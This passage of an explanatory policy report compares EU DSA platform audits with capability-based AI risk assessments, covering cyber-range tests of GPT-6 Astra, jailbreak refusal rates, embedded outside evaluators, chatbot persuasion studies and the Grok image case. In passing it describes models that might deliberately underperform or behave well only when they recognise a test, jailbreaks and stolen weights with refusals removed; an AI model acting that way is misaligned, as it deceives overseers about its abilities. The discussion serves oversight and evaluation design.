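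| Reduce the risks, 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were most often satisfied with how companies met the duty to keep documents, which is the easiest to check. On the other three duties, auditors still commented mostly on process, such as the need for better documentation of how companies assess new features. KPMG reports that companies still had trouble linking countermeasures to measurable controls. It interprets the large number of comments as a sign that auditors need more guidance on these articles.

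Across all obligations, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%. KPMG describes this as a steady improvement, which may be too generous. Its three percentages for each year add up to 100%, so they apparently leave out the obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. X's negative results from 2024 on Articles 34(2) and 35(1) disappeared from the count because BDO then gave no verdict, not because the results became positive.

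The figures may also exaggerate the change in Wikipedia's results, from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share in 2025. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied that opinion to every obligation within the article.

The results on illegal content were also worse in some respects. The DSA requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content about the decision and how to challenge it. Negative conclusions on that duty rose from 15% to 43%. Auditors may have been more willing to criticise late replies partly because they are much easier to verify than effects on civic discourse.

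### The 2026 round so far

Scott and Jahangir (2026) wrote in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December that companies had not yet published all the documents for the third round. They cautioned that the reports measure companies against the DSA's stated risks and don't establish whether users are safe.

The scope of the audits has grown. Compact expected this round to include the code of conduct on disinformation, for services that have signed it, and new rules on researchers' access to data. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are not binding, but auditors can use them as an outside benchmark. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their procedures with the guidelines.

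Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification throughout its service, arguing that it would drive people to less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI, rejected this reasoning and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub has kept its policy despite both ratings, and an auditor can't impose a penalty.

Generative AI now appears throughout the companies' risk assessments. X acknowledged that AI can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images made elsewhere. The Commission, however, is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced such images. An auditor who followed the European Contact Group's guidance would probably give no verdict on X's assessment.

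TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir could not tell whether TikTok had labelled all the AI-generated videos on the platform. To estimate how many it had missed, an auditor would need a random sample of the videos without labels and a reliable way to recognise the AI-generated ones.

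## What evidence assessors ask for when a risk is defined by capability

An assessor who asks whether a model can break into a well-defended network can learn a lot from one success, whereas an auditor estimating how many AI-generated videos TikTok failed to label needs a rate. Cyber attack is a good category for examining capability evidence because OpenAI's "Critical" threshold describes what a model must be able to do, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a detailed test of two OpenAI models in December 2026.

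### From threshold to safety case

Assessors start with a *threat scenario*, a description of who would attack, what they want and what currently stops them. If a small criminal group wants to steal a company's research data but has nobody skilled enough to get in, the assessor needs to know whether the model can do the missing specialist's job. The model's speed and cost would matter more if the group already had a specialist and lacked only time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members also have to weigh the benefits to defenders, who can use many of the same skills.

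Assessors then ask for tests of the model itself. These range from short exercises to *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long series of steps. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests that the security company Irregular ran with OpenAI. On the set built from real systems, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

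A capability score depends on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. An assessor asks which tools the model had, how long it could work, how much money the testers spent and how many times they tried. The assessor also asks whether the testers had switched off the model's refusals, because a model that refuses to hack scores the same as one that can't.

The wording of the threshold determines whether the assessor also needs a study with human participants. Google DeepMind's cyber level concerns the extra ability a model gives an attacker, so testing for it requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns attacks the model carries out without human help, so tests of the model alone can be enough.

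Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 people attempt a harmless security exercise with the model and 40 similar people attempt it without. Twelve of the first group succeed and six of the second, so the success rates are 30% and 15%. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.15 × 0.85/40) ≈ 0.18

or 18 percentage points. The model appears to double people's chances, but the result is compatible with no help at all. Halving the margin would take four times as many people. The assessor also has to check what the second group could use. If the baseline is a world without generative AI, the organisers have to keep the participants away from ordinary search engines that now give AI answers.

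Tests of ability usually run with the safeguards off, so separate tests have to show whether the safeguards work. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which are attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts on Astra would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59).

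Real jailbreak attempts aren't independent of one another. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter refusals to those it considers high risk. An assessor would want to test these safeguards together, including how soon OpenAI notices a persistent attacker. OpenAI retests its models against jailbreaks it has already found and runs new automated attacks. Outsiders who invent their own attacks would provide stronger evidence, since they don't share the company's assumptions.

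Refusals do not protect against someone who steals the model's weights and removes the refusals. An assessor would ask for records of who can access the weights, details of the alarms that would detect copying, and the results of break-in attempts by hired testers. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI tightened its security controls and internal handling of Astra after it could not rule out the Critical level. A list of new controls is useful to an assessor, but only testing can show whether they would stop a determined thief.

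The developer then assembles the evidence into a written safety case. The argument can be short if the model can't carry out the attack, because the developer doesn't need strong safeguards against it. Once the model can carry it out, the developer has to show that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards, that the company would notice if they did, and that nobody can easily steal the weights. An assessor looks for the weakest part of this argument, because a good refusal rate doesn't compensate for weights that a junior employee could copy.

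### What successes and failures prove

One success shows that a model has an ability, at least under the conditions of the test. AISI's earlier range "The Last Ones" simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. Both versions had the ability, but if the older one's true success rate was 30%, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 34% chance of seeing no success (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

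Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better, because two equally capable models would differ by at least three successes roughly a quarter of the time.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes. By the rule of three, a result of 0 successes in 50 attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of about 6%. An attacker with that rate would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.94^12 ≈ 0.52). If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, many criminals could afford 12 attempts.

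The 6% limit also applies only to the effort the testers made. Someone with better tools, a larger budget or cleverer instructions might succeed most of the time with the same model, and more attempts with the original set-up wouldn't reveal this. An assessor should therefore treat 500 failures with poor tools as weaker evidence than 50 with very good ones.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gives this *evaluation awareness* as one of three reasons why tests of a finished model are insufficient. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, so a failure might not show that it lacks the capability. Evaluation awareness casts much less doubt on a success, because the model couldn't fake a real break-in.

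In tests of a model's *behaviour*, awareness of being tested causes the opposite problem. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the good result is misleading. Assessors therefore try to read the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, which may show that it suspected a test.

### AISI's test of the two Astra models

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier AISI ranges,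 Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find.

Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI gave the models nothing except the objective of gaining administrative control of the research part of the network.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
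| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to withstand the models for much longer.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which gives 95% confidence that its true success rate on this range is above about 78%, since 0.78^12 ≈ 0.05. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives about 76%, but it leaves out the unfinished runs. If those runs would have failed, the true rate could be lower.

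AISI listed many reasons to treat the results with caution. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. One Windows protection was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest updates, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, while most organisations now rely partly on cloud services.

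Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for a test of ability. The missing defenders and the setup error are more of a problem because they make it less clear how well defended the target was. However, AISI noted that better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved the results.

One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to exploit unknown flaws in many real systems. Zero Energy was a single simulated network, so it provides little evidence on whether the models can do this. It comes much closer to the other way, which is to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

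AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's view that both models are Critical. "Support" seems the right word, because 12 runs on one network show how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can beat that network, but success on 12 different networks would be much stronger evidence about hardened targets in general. Still, the test makes it very hard to argue that OpenAI's earlier caution over Astra was unnecessary.

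AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so its result is much less direct evidence about a threshold like Google DeepMind's, which an assessor would still have to test with people.

### What the EU code requires of outside evaluators

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice commit to having independent outside evaluators test the model for systemic risks, as defined in the AI Act, in addition to testing it themselves (Safety and Security chapter, Appendix 3.5). To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and adequate information security. The developer must give them sufficient access, information and time.

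The code lets a developer go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has been through the full assessment. The second is when the developer searched early and found no one qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

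The second exception is understandable, since few people can competently test whether a model helps with biological weapons. But the developer judges who is qualified, so it could use the exception after a half-hearted search, even if qualified testers exist. The AI Office can at least look into this, because the developer must include the available outside reports in its model report or justify their absence.

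The code also covers research after release. Signatories should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and their disclosure policies normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. However, the code doesn't require an outside opinion on whether the developer kept all its commitments, which is roughly what a DSA audit provides.

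### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. He wanted them to check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

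Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. The first report from this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

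Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they still have to trust METR's reading of material that METR says often had several plausible interpretations.

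In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside.

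Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since Anthropic invited it in and it has no legal power to stay. But Gyges's "no" goes too far if a meaningful check includes telling the public what a company has withheld. METR did this in its first report, and was clearer about its evidence than many of the first DSA auditors were.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on the excerpts from that announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and on the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

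| Assessor | Subject | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
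| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

Apollo's terms let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

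Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, faces a stricter limit. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access. Transluce can publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

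Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI was doing this voluntarily. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

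### How closely the scope follows the capability lists

OpenAI used to commission outside tests that largely matched its list of dangerous capabilities. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, the feasibility of planning laboratory work, and offensive cybersecurity. Irregular's later tests of GPT-6 Astra also fall under the cyber category.

The four embedded assessors examine alignment and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. Their agreed subjects do not include biological weapons or cyber attack, and are closer to the EU code's "loss of control" than to the three capabilities that OpenAI tracks. METR's first report at Anthropic fits a capability list much better, because Anthropic has a threshold for automated AI research.

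The Hugging Face incident probably helps explain the change. Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. For example, the company decides whether monitoring covers every running copy. An assessor who checked only the listed capabilities could establish that a model was dangerous without finding out that nobody was monitoring it.

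OpenAI has also tried to influence what outside assessors examine and how. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before publication.

### What the categories cause, and what has other causes

DSA audits and capability assessments differ in many ways, and several comparisons suggest that not all of these differences come from the risk categories.

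Access depends much more on law and contracts than on how the risk is defined. A DSA auditor has a legal right to data and staff, while Transluce has the access that OpenAI agreed to. A law based on capability can also give deep access, as the AI Act does for the European Commission. Apollo, METR and Transluce all study alignment at OpenAI but have negotiated different terms of access.

Contracts also influence which risks assessors examine. Transluce researches child safety, one of the DSA's concerns, but its agreement with OpenAI covers only alignment tests. Neither a lack of expertise nor the nature of language models explains why the agreement leaves out child safety.

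The evidence requested also depends on the assessor's profession. EY relied more on documents than FTI Consulting did, although both worked with the same DSA categories. Document checks can also be used for capability-based risks. Anthropic has promised an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, and an accountant could do much of that work without testing a model.

A capability category does not always lead to a test of one model before its release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought and other non-public information. METR assessed the companies as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so it looks more like a DSA audit than AISI's test of Astra.

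Some secrecy comes from the risk category itself, because a detailed account of a successful cyber attack could help someone repeat it. Anthropic also made redactions for commercial reasons, and a DSA auditor might have to protect trade secrets for the same reasons.

The risk category most clearly affects how an assessor interprets a result. A model that breaks into a hardened network once in 50 attempts has shown a dangerous ability. But if a chatbot gives the wrong voting date once in 50 answers, the auditor still needs to know how many people asked, because that error rate would produce 20,000 wrong answers to a million questions and two to a hundred.

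Suppose Anthropic asked METR's six employees to find out whether Claude ranks job applicants lower when their names sound foreign. Their contract, skills and access could stay the same, but they would need different evidence. They would test the model with its safeguards on, using thousands of ordinary applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and they would want to know how employers use the rankings. Pushing the model to its best performance would be a mistake, because its normal behavior is what affects applicants.

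## Persuasion and manipulation, a risk that fits both kinds of category

Assessing political influence, unlike assessing hacking or hiring bias, requires evidence of both a model's best performance and its normal behaviour. Before a model is released, testers can measure how well it changes people's minds, but the damage to an election also depends on how many voters talk to it and what it tells them. EU law covers this risk under both kinds of category, and OpenAI has moved it from one list to another.

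### Three words that people mix up

*Persuasion* means changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, and most of it is harmless. A chatbot that accurately explains how a party's housing policy would lower a voter's rent may persuade that voter. *Manipulation* bypasses a person's judgement, for instance through deception, pressure or a hidden purpose. If the chatbot poses as a neutral adviser but presents only the facts that help one party, it manipulates the voter even though every fact is true. *Disinformation* is false information spread to deceive, and it may fail to persuade anybody.

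If the wrong voting date from the first section was a simple error, it is none of these and is usually called *misinformation*.

An auditor has to check for persuasion, disinformation and manipulation in different ways. A survey can detect persuasion. A fact-checker can identify false statements, but proving disinformation also requires evidence of intent. Manipulation is the hardest to check for, because someone has to judge whether the method was unfair.

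### How EU law describes the risk

Point (c) of the DSA's Article 34 covers negative effects on civic discourse and elections, whatever method caused them. The article doesn't mention persuasion, and it uses "manipulation" to mean manipulation of the *service*, such as through fake accounts. Article 25 separately prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, a rule aimed at tricks such as hiding the button that cancels a subscription. Hacker and colleagues attribute the lack of detailed guidance on point (c) to persistent disagreement among EU countries over how platforms should handle political speech.

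The EU code's definition of harmful manipulation, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, covers "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It puts particular emphasis on multi-turn conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect. Because the definition treats persuasion only as a means of distortion, a model that persuades people with good arguments isn't necessarily dangerous.

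The code treats a risk that grows with a model's reach as more likely to be systemic. A developer can therefore include reach in its analysis, but its risk tiers must still refer to the model's abilities.

| Invented case | DSA, point (c) | EU code, harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot on a designated service gives a million people the wrong voting date by mistake | Covered | Not covered, since nobody is distorting beliefs strategically |
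| A campaign secretly uses a model to talk hundreds of thousands of voters round | Covered if it happens on a designated service | Covered |
| A model talks one minister into a disastrous decision in private | Hard to fit | Covered, as the minister is a high-stakes decision-maker |
| Fake accounts spread false stories that people wrote themselves | Covered on a designated service | Not covered, since no model is involved |

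The AI Act also prohibits some manipulation regardless of how capable the system is. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. California's SB 53 does not name manipulation among the kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic.

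### OpenAI dropped the risk and Google DeepMind added it

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, it said that the risk did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company pointed to its work on standards and state laws for showing where content came from. It also said it would rely on its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations, which are organised, often secret attempts to sway public opinion.

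Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its usage rules.

OpenAI did not say which of its criteria persuasion fails to meet. The most likely one is severity, because a stolen election need not cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage. Persuasion more plausibly meets the irremediability criterion, since elections are rarely rerun.

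The risk returned in May 2026 in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, where the company calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three specified risks, but not yet for manipulation. The document also sets no tiers for manipulation, although the code requires them. It is a public summary, so the full version that OpenAI sends to the AI Office may contain some.

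OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework when it rated Astra as Critical for cyber on 1 September 2026. So manipulation is on the list OpenAI keeps for regulators but was not among the categories it tracked under its own framework.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Asked how the company was limiting the danger, a representative told Axios that it had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

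The level is still in the April 2026 version. According to Google DeepMind, a model reaches it if people could use the model to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and this would reasonably result in additional harm at severe scale. The company calls this level exploratory. It has a lower, tracked level for biological weapons but not for manipulation, so a model that could do significant but not severe damage through manipulation would not reach any threshold.

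The companies agree more than their lists suggest. Both say that research on the risk is early, and both expect society to provide part of the defence. Google DeepMind expects the harm to develop relatively slowly, so it considers moderate security for the model's weights sufficient. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow harm can be a reason to leave a risk off the list.

OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. This is a reasonable way to catch influence operations, because a test can't predict who will run one. OpenAI can see which accounts ask its models for propaganda, but it can't see how many people read the results on Facebook or X. Monitoring also starts too late if the model's own conversations are changing votes. Two large experiments published in December 2025 show that researchers can measure that effect before release.

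### How far a conversation with AI moves people

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reports four randomised experiments. Three concerned national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and the fourth concerned a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. Each participant exchanged a few messages with a chatbot that argued for one side.

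More than 2,000 people took part in the American election experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a scale from 0 to 100. This doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 still strongly prefers Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about ten points.

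These effects were substantially larger than studies usually find for political advertising. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, which would be roughly 1.3 points for the Trump voters. According to Lin and colleagues, the chatbots worked mainly by offering facts and arguments, not by psychological tricks.

The other experiment, reported by Hackenburg and colleagues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), was much bigger and examined what makes a model persuasive. It included nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models, 707 political issues and more than 91,000 conversations, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025).

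Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.6 percentage points, so a model with a hundred times less would be about 3.2 points weaker. Training a finished model specifically to persuade had a larger effect, raising its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the right instructions raised it by up to 27%. One training method used a *reward model*, which scores possible replies so that the system can send the most persuasive one.

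The most persuasive models made more claims per conversation. The researchers gave the chatbots randomly chosen instructions, counted the claims each set of instructions produced, and compared the averages with participants' opinions afterwards. Random assignment rules out the possibility that talkative or open-minded participants drew more claims out of the chatbot. It doesn't quite prove that the claims persuaded participants, because instructions that produce more claims may also change a model's tone or the quality of its arguments.

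Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the election experiments, the chatbots also sometimes got facts wrong, especially when supporting right-wing positions. Vargiu and Nai find it worrying that this happened even when the chatbots were explicitly told to be truthful. A campaign could therefore spread false information just by asking a chatbot to be persuasive, without anyone choosing a particular lie.

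These results suggest that the most advanced models are not the only ones that matter, because training a smaller model to persuade could make up for much of the difference in size. The code partly addresses this by requiring testers to match the methods that people misusing the model could use. If a campaign could train the model to persuade, testing only the ordinary version would not be enough.

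An important limit of the experiments, which Nature Asia (2025) points out for the election study, is that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could bias the results in either direction. People who have been warned may be harder to convince, so hidden influence could work better. But participants also agreed to talk politics with a machine for several minutes, whereas an ordinary voter can end the conversation and may hear from the other side the same evening.

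### A trial of the model, or data on its users

An auditor who treats manipulation as a capability would ask for a controlled trial. Google DeepMind (2026) has published a suitable design. Researchers record participants' opinions on a subject, then randomly assign them to one of three groups: no AI, an AI with explicit steering, or an AI with non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure opinions again and test behaviour as well, because a model can change someone's stated view without changing what they do. Google DeepMind assesses both how well manipulation works and how readily the model uses it.

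The auditor would also want a follow-up after a month, a check of the model's claims and results from a version trained to persuade. Small effects require a lot of people. Suppose, as an illustration, that opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. To measure the difference between two groups to within 1 point at 95% confidence, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 × 25 / 1)² ≈ 4,800

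people. A comparison of many models can therefore run into tens of thousands of participants.

An auditor who starts from harm to elections would ask instead whom the AI system reached, what it told them and how that affected them. For a chatbot, the evidence on reach would include the number of people who discussed the election with it, by region, language and week. A random sample of those conversations would show whether the chatbot favoured a side, made false claims or sent people to official sources. Political opinions are sensitive personal data, so the provider would have to protect users' identities.

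The effect is difficult to measure because a log can show that someone read an answer, but not whether it changed their vote. The provider could randomly give some users a version that refers them to the electoral authority more often, then survey both groups. This would be easier to defend than exposing voters to a deliberately persuasive version before a real election, but it would measure only the benefit of that countermeasure, not the chatbot's whole influence.

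### Persuasive power multiplied by reach

Suppose two chatbots favour the same candidate before an election. In its simplest form, the calculation is

votes changed = voters who discuss the election with the chatbot × share whose vote it changes.

All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Voters who discuss the election with it | Share whose vote it changes | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
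| Chatbot A | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Chatbot B | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

Chatbot A is 50 times more persuasive, but Chatbot B changes ten times as many votes. If the candidate wins by 8,000 votes, only Chatbot B has decided the election.

A trial would probably flag the wrong chatbot. With 1,000 people in each of two groups and a close race, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.4 percentage points. The trial could barely detect Chatbot A's effect of 5 points and could not detect Chatbot B's effect of 0.1 points. Measuring Chatbot B's effect to within 0.1 points would take almost two million people per group.

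Data on reach alone would also mislead auditors. A chatbot that discusses the election with 10 million people and changes no votes would look as dangerous as Chatbot B. Chatbot A would look negligible, although it would change 50,000 votes if it grew to discuss the election with a million users. An auditor who saw only its small audience would have no reason to ask for stronger safeguards before it grew.

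Even with both kinds of evidence, the auditor has to choose carefully which numbers to multiply. If the conversations took place a month before the vote and only a third of the effect lasted, Chatbot B would change about 3,300 votes and no longer decide the result. The estimate should also use the number of users who talk about the election, not the provider's total number of users. If only one in fifty of Chatbot B's 10 million users talked about the election, Chatbot B would change 200 votes, fewer than Chatbot A.

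## Which risks each set of categories misses

Harmful manipulation appears in both kinds of category, but other serious dangers appear in only one, and a few fit neither. A risk can go unexamined because the rules have no category for it, because the law doesn't apply to the company or model in question (a gap in *coverage*), or because no one enforces the law. These failures need different remedies, since adding a category won't help if the existing ones go unenforced, and stricter enforcement won't affect a company that the law doesn't cover.

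Defenders of the present rules can point out that most of them contain an open clause. The DSA's four categories are a minimum, and developers who sign the EU's code must look beyond its examples of harm. A diligent company could use such a clause to assess almost any risk, so each case below also raises the question of whether an open clause could have covered the risk and, if so, why the risk was still missed.

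### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could get the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real people by supplying only a picture and a few words. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok altered photographs to show children undressed and in sexualised positions, and that at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse were made and spread on X.

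An assessor working from a list of dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to look for this. Almost any modern image editor can alter a photograph in this way, so testing whether the model can do it is pointless. The assessor would need to know how often the product refuses. If people ask a chatbot for 50,000 such pictures a day, a filter that blocks 99% of the requests still lets through 500 a day, or more than 180,000 a year.

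The open clause in the capability-based categories was too weak to help. Grok's developer, xAI, had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, but under the code xAI could decide for itself whether this risk was systemic.

The DSA's risk categories covered the images, which fall under illegal content, gender-based violence and the protection of minors, and its rules applied to X as a designated service. Yet according to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. In the reports, X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access. In one of them, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classified its spread as a low risk.

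Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system", the DSA's term for systems that a provider must include in its assessment. This seems to answer any objection from X that Grok is a separate product. X would have had a duty even if an unrelated company had made Grok, because point (a) covers the spread of illegal content through a service, whoever produced that content.

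The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risks "seem to have materialised". The Commission is examining whether X diligently assessed and reduced them, and whether it carried out a separate risk assessment before adding Grok's functions, as the DSA requires for a feature likely to have a critical impact. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that opening the case does not prejudge its outcome, and that the Irish regulator is taking part.

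In early December, Vergnolle still treated the outcome as open. The Commission is also still investigating X's recommender systems. It began that investigation in December 2023 and extended it in January 2026.

Weak enforcement is therefore the best explanation on the DSA side, though the company failed first. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A pre-launch assessment might have exposed this, but under the DSA the provider is the first to judge whether a feature needs one.

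### The ban on "nudification" apps

EU lawmakers responded by adding a ban on systems that make such images to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and requires no risk assessment. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

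Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. This criticism is fair for X, which the DSA already covered, but less convincing for small websites and apps whose only function is to undress people in photographs. A site with three million EU users is far below the DSA's threshold of 45 million, so even a stricter Commission couldn't make it assess its risks. The ban closes this gap because it applies regardless of how many users a site has.

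The DSA is still useful for cutting off the routes to such sites. On the day the ban began, the Commission requested information under the DSA from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop people downloading illegal apps.

But enforcement has started slowly. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the biggest sites were still online the day the ban began, and that most of the biggest were accessible in at least two EU countries. Millions of people in the EU visit them, and outsiders can't verify any safeguards the sites have. One day is too soon to judge a law, but the Commission is accepting comments on its draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so companies and regulators have to apply the ban before the guidance on what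 it covers is final.

### Discrimination and false answers

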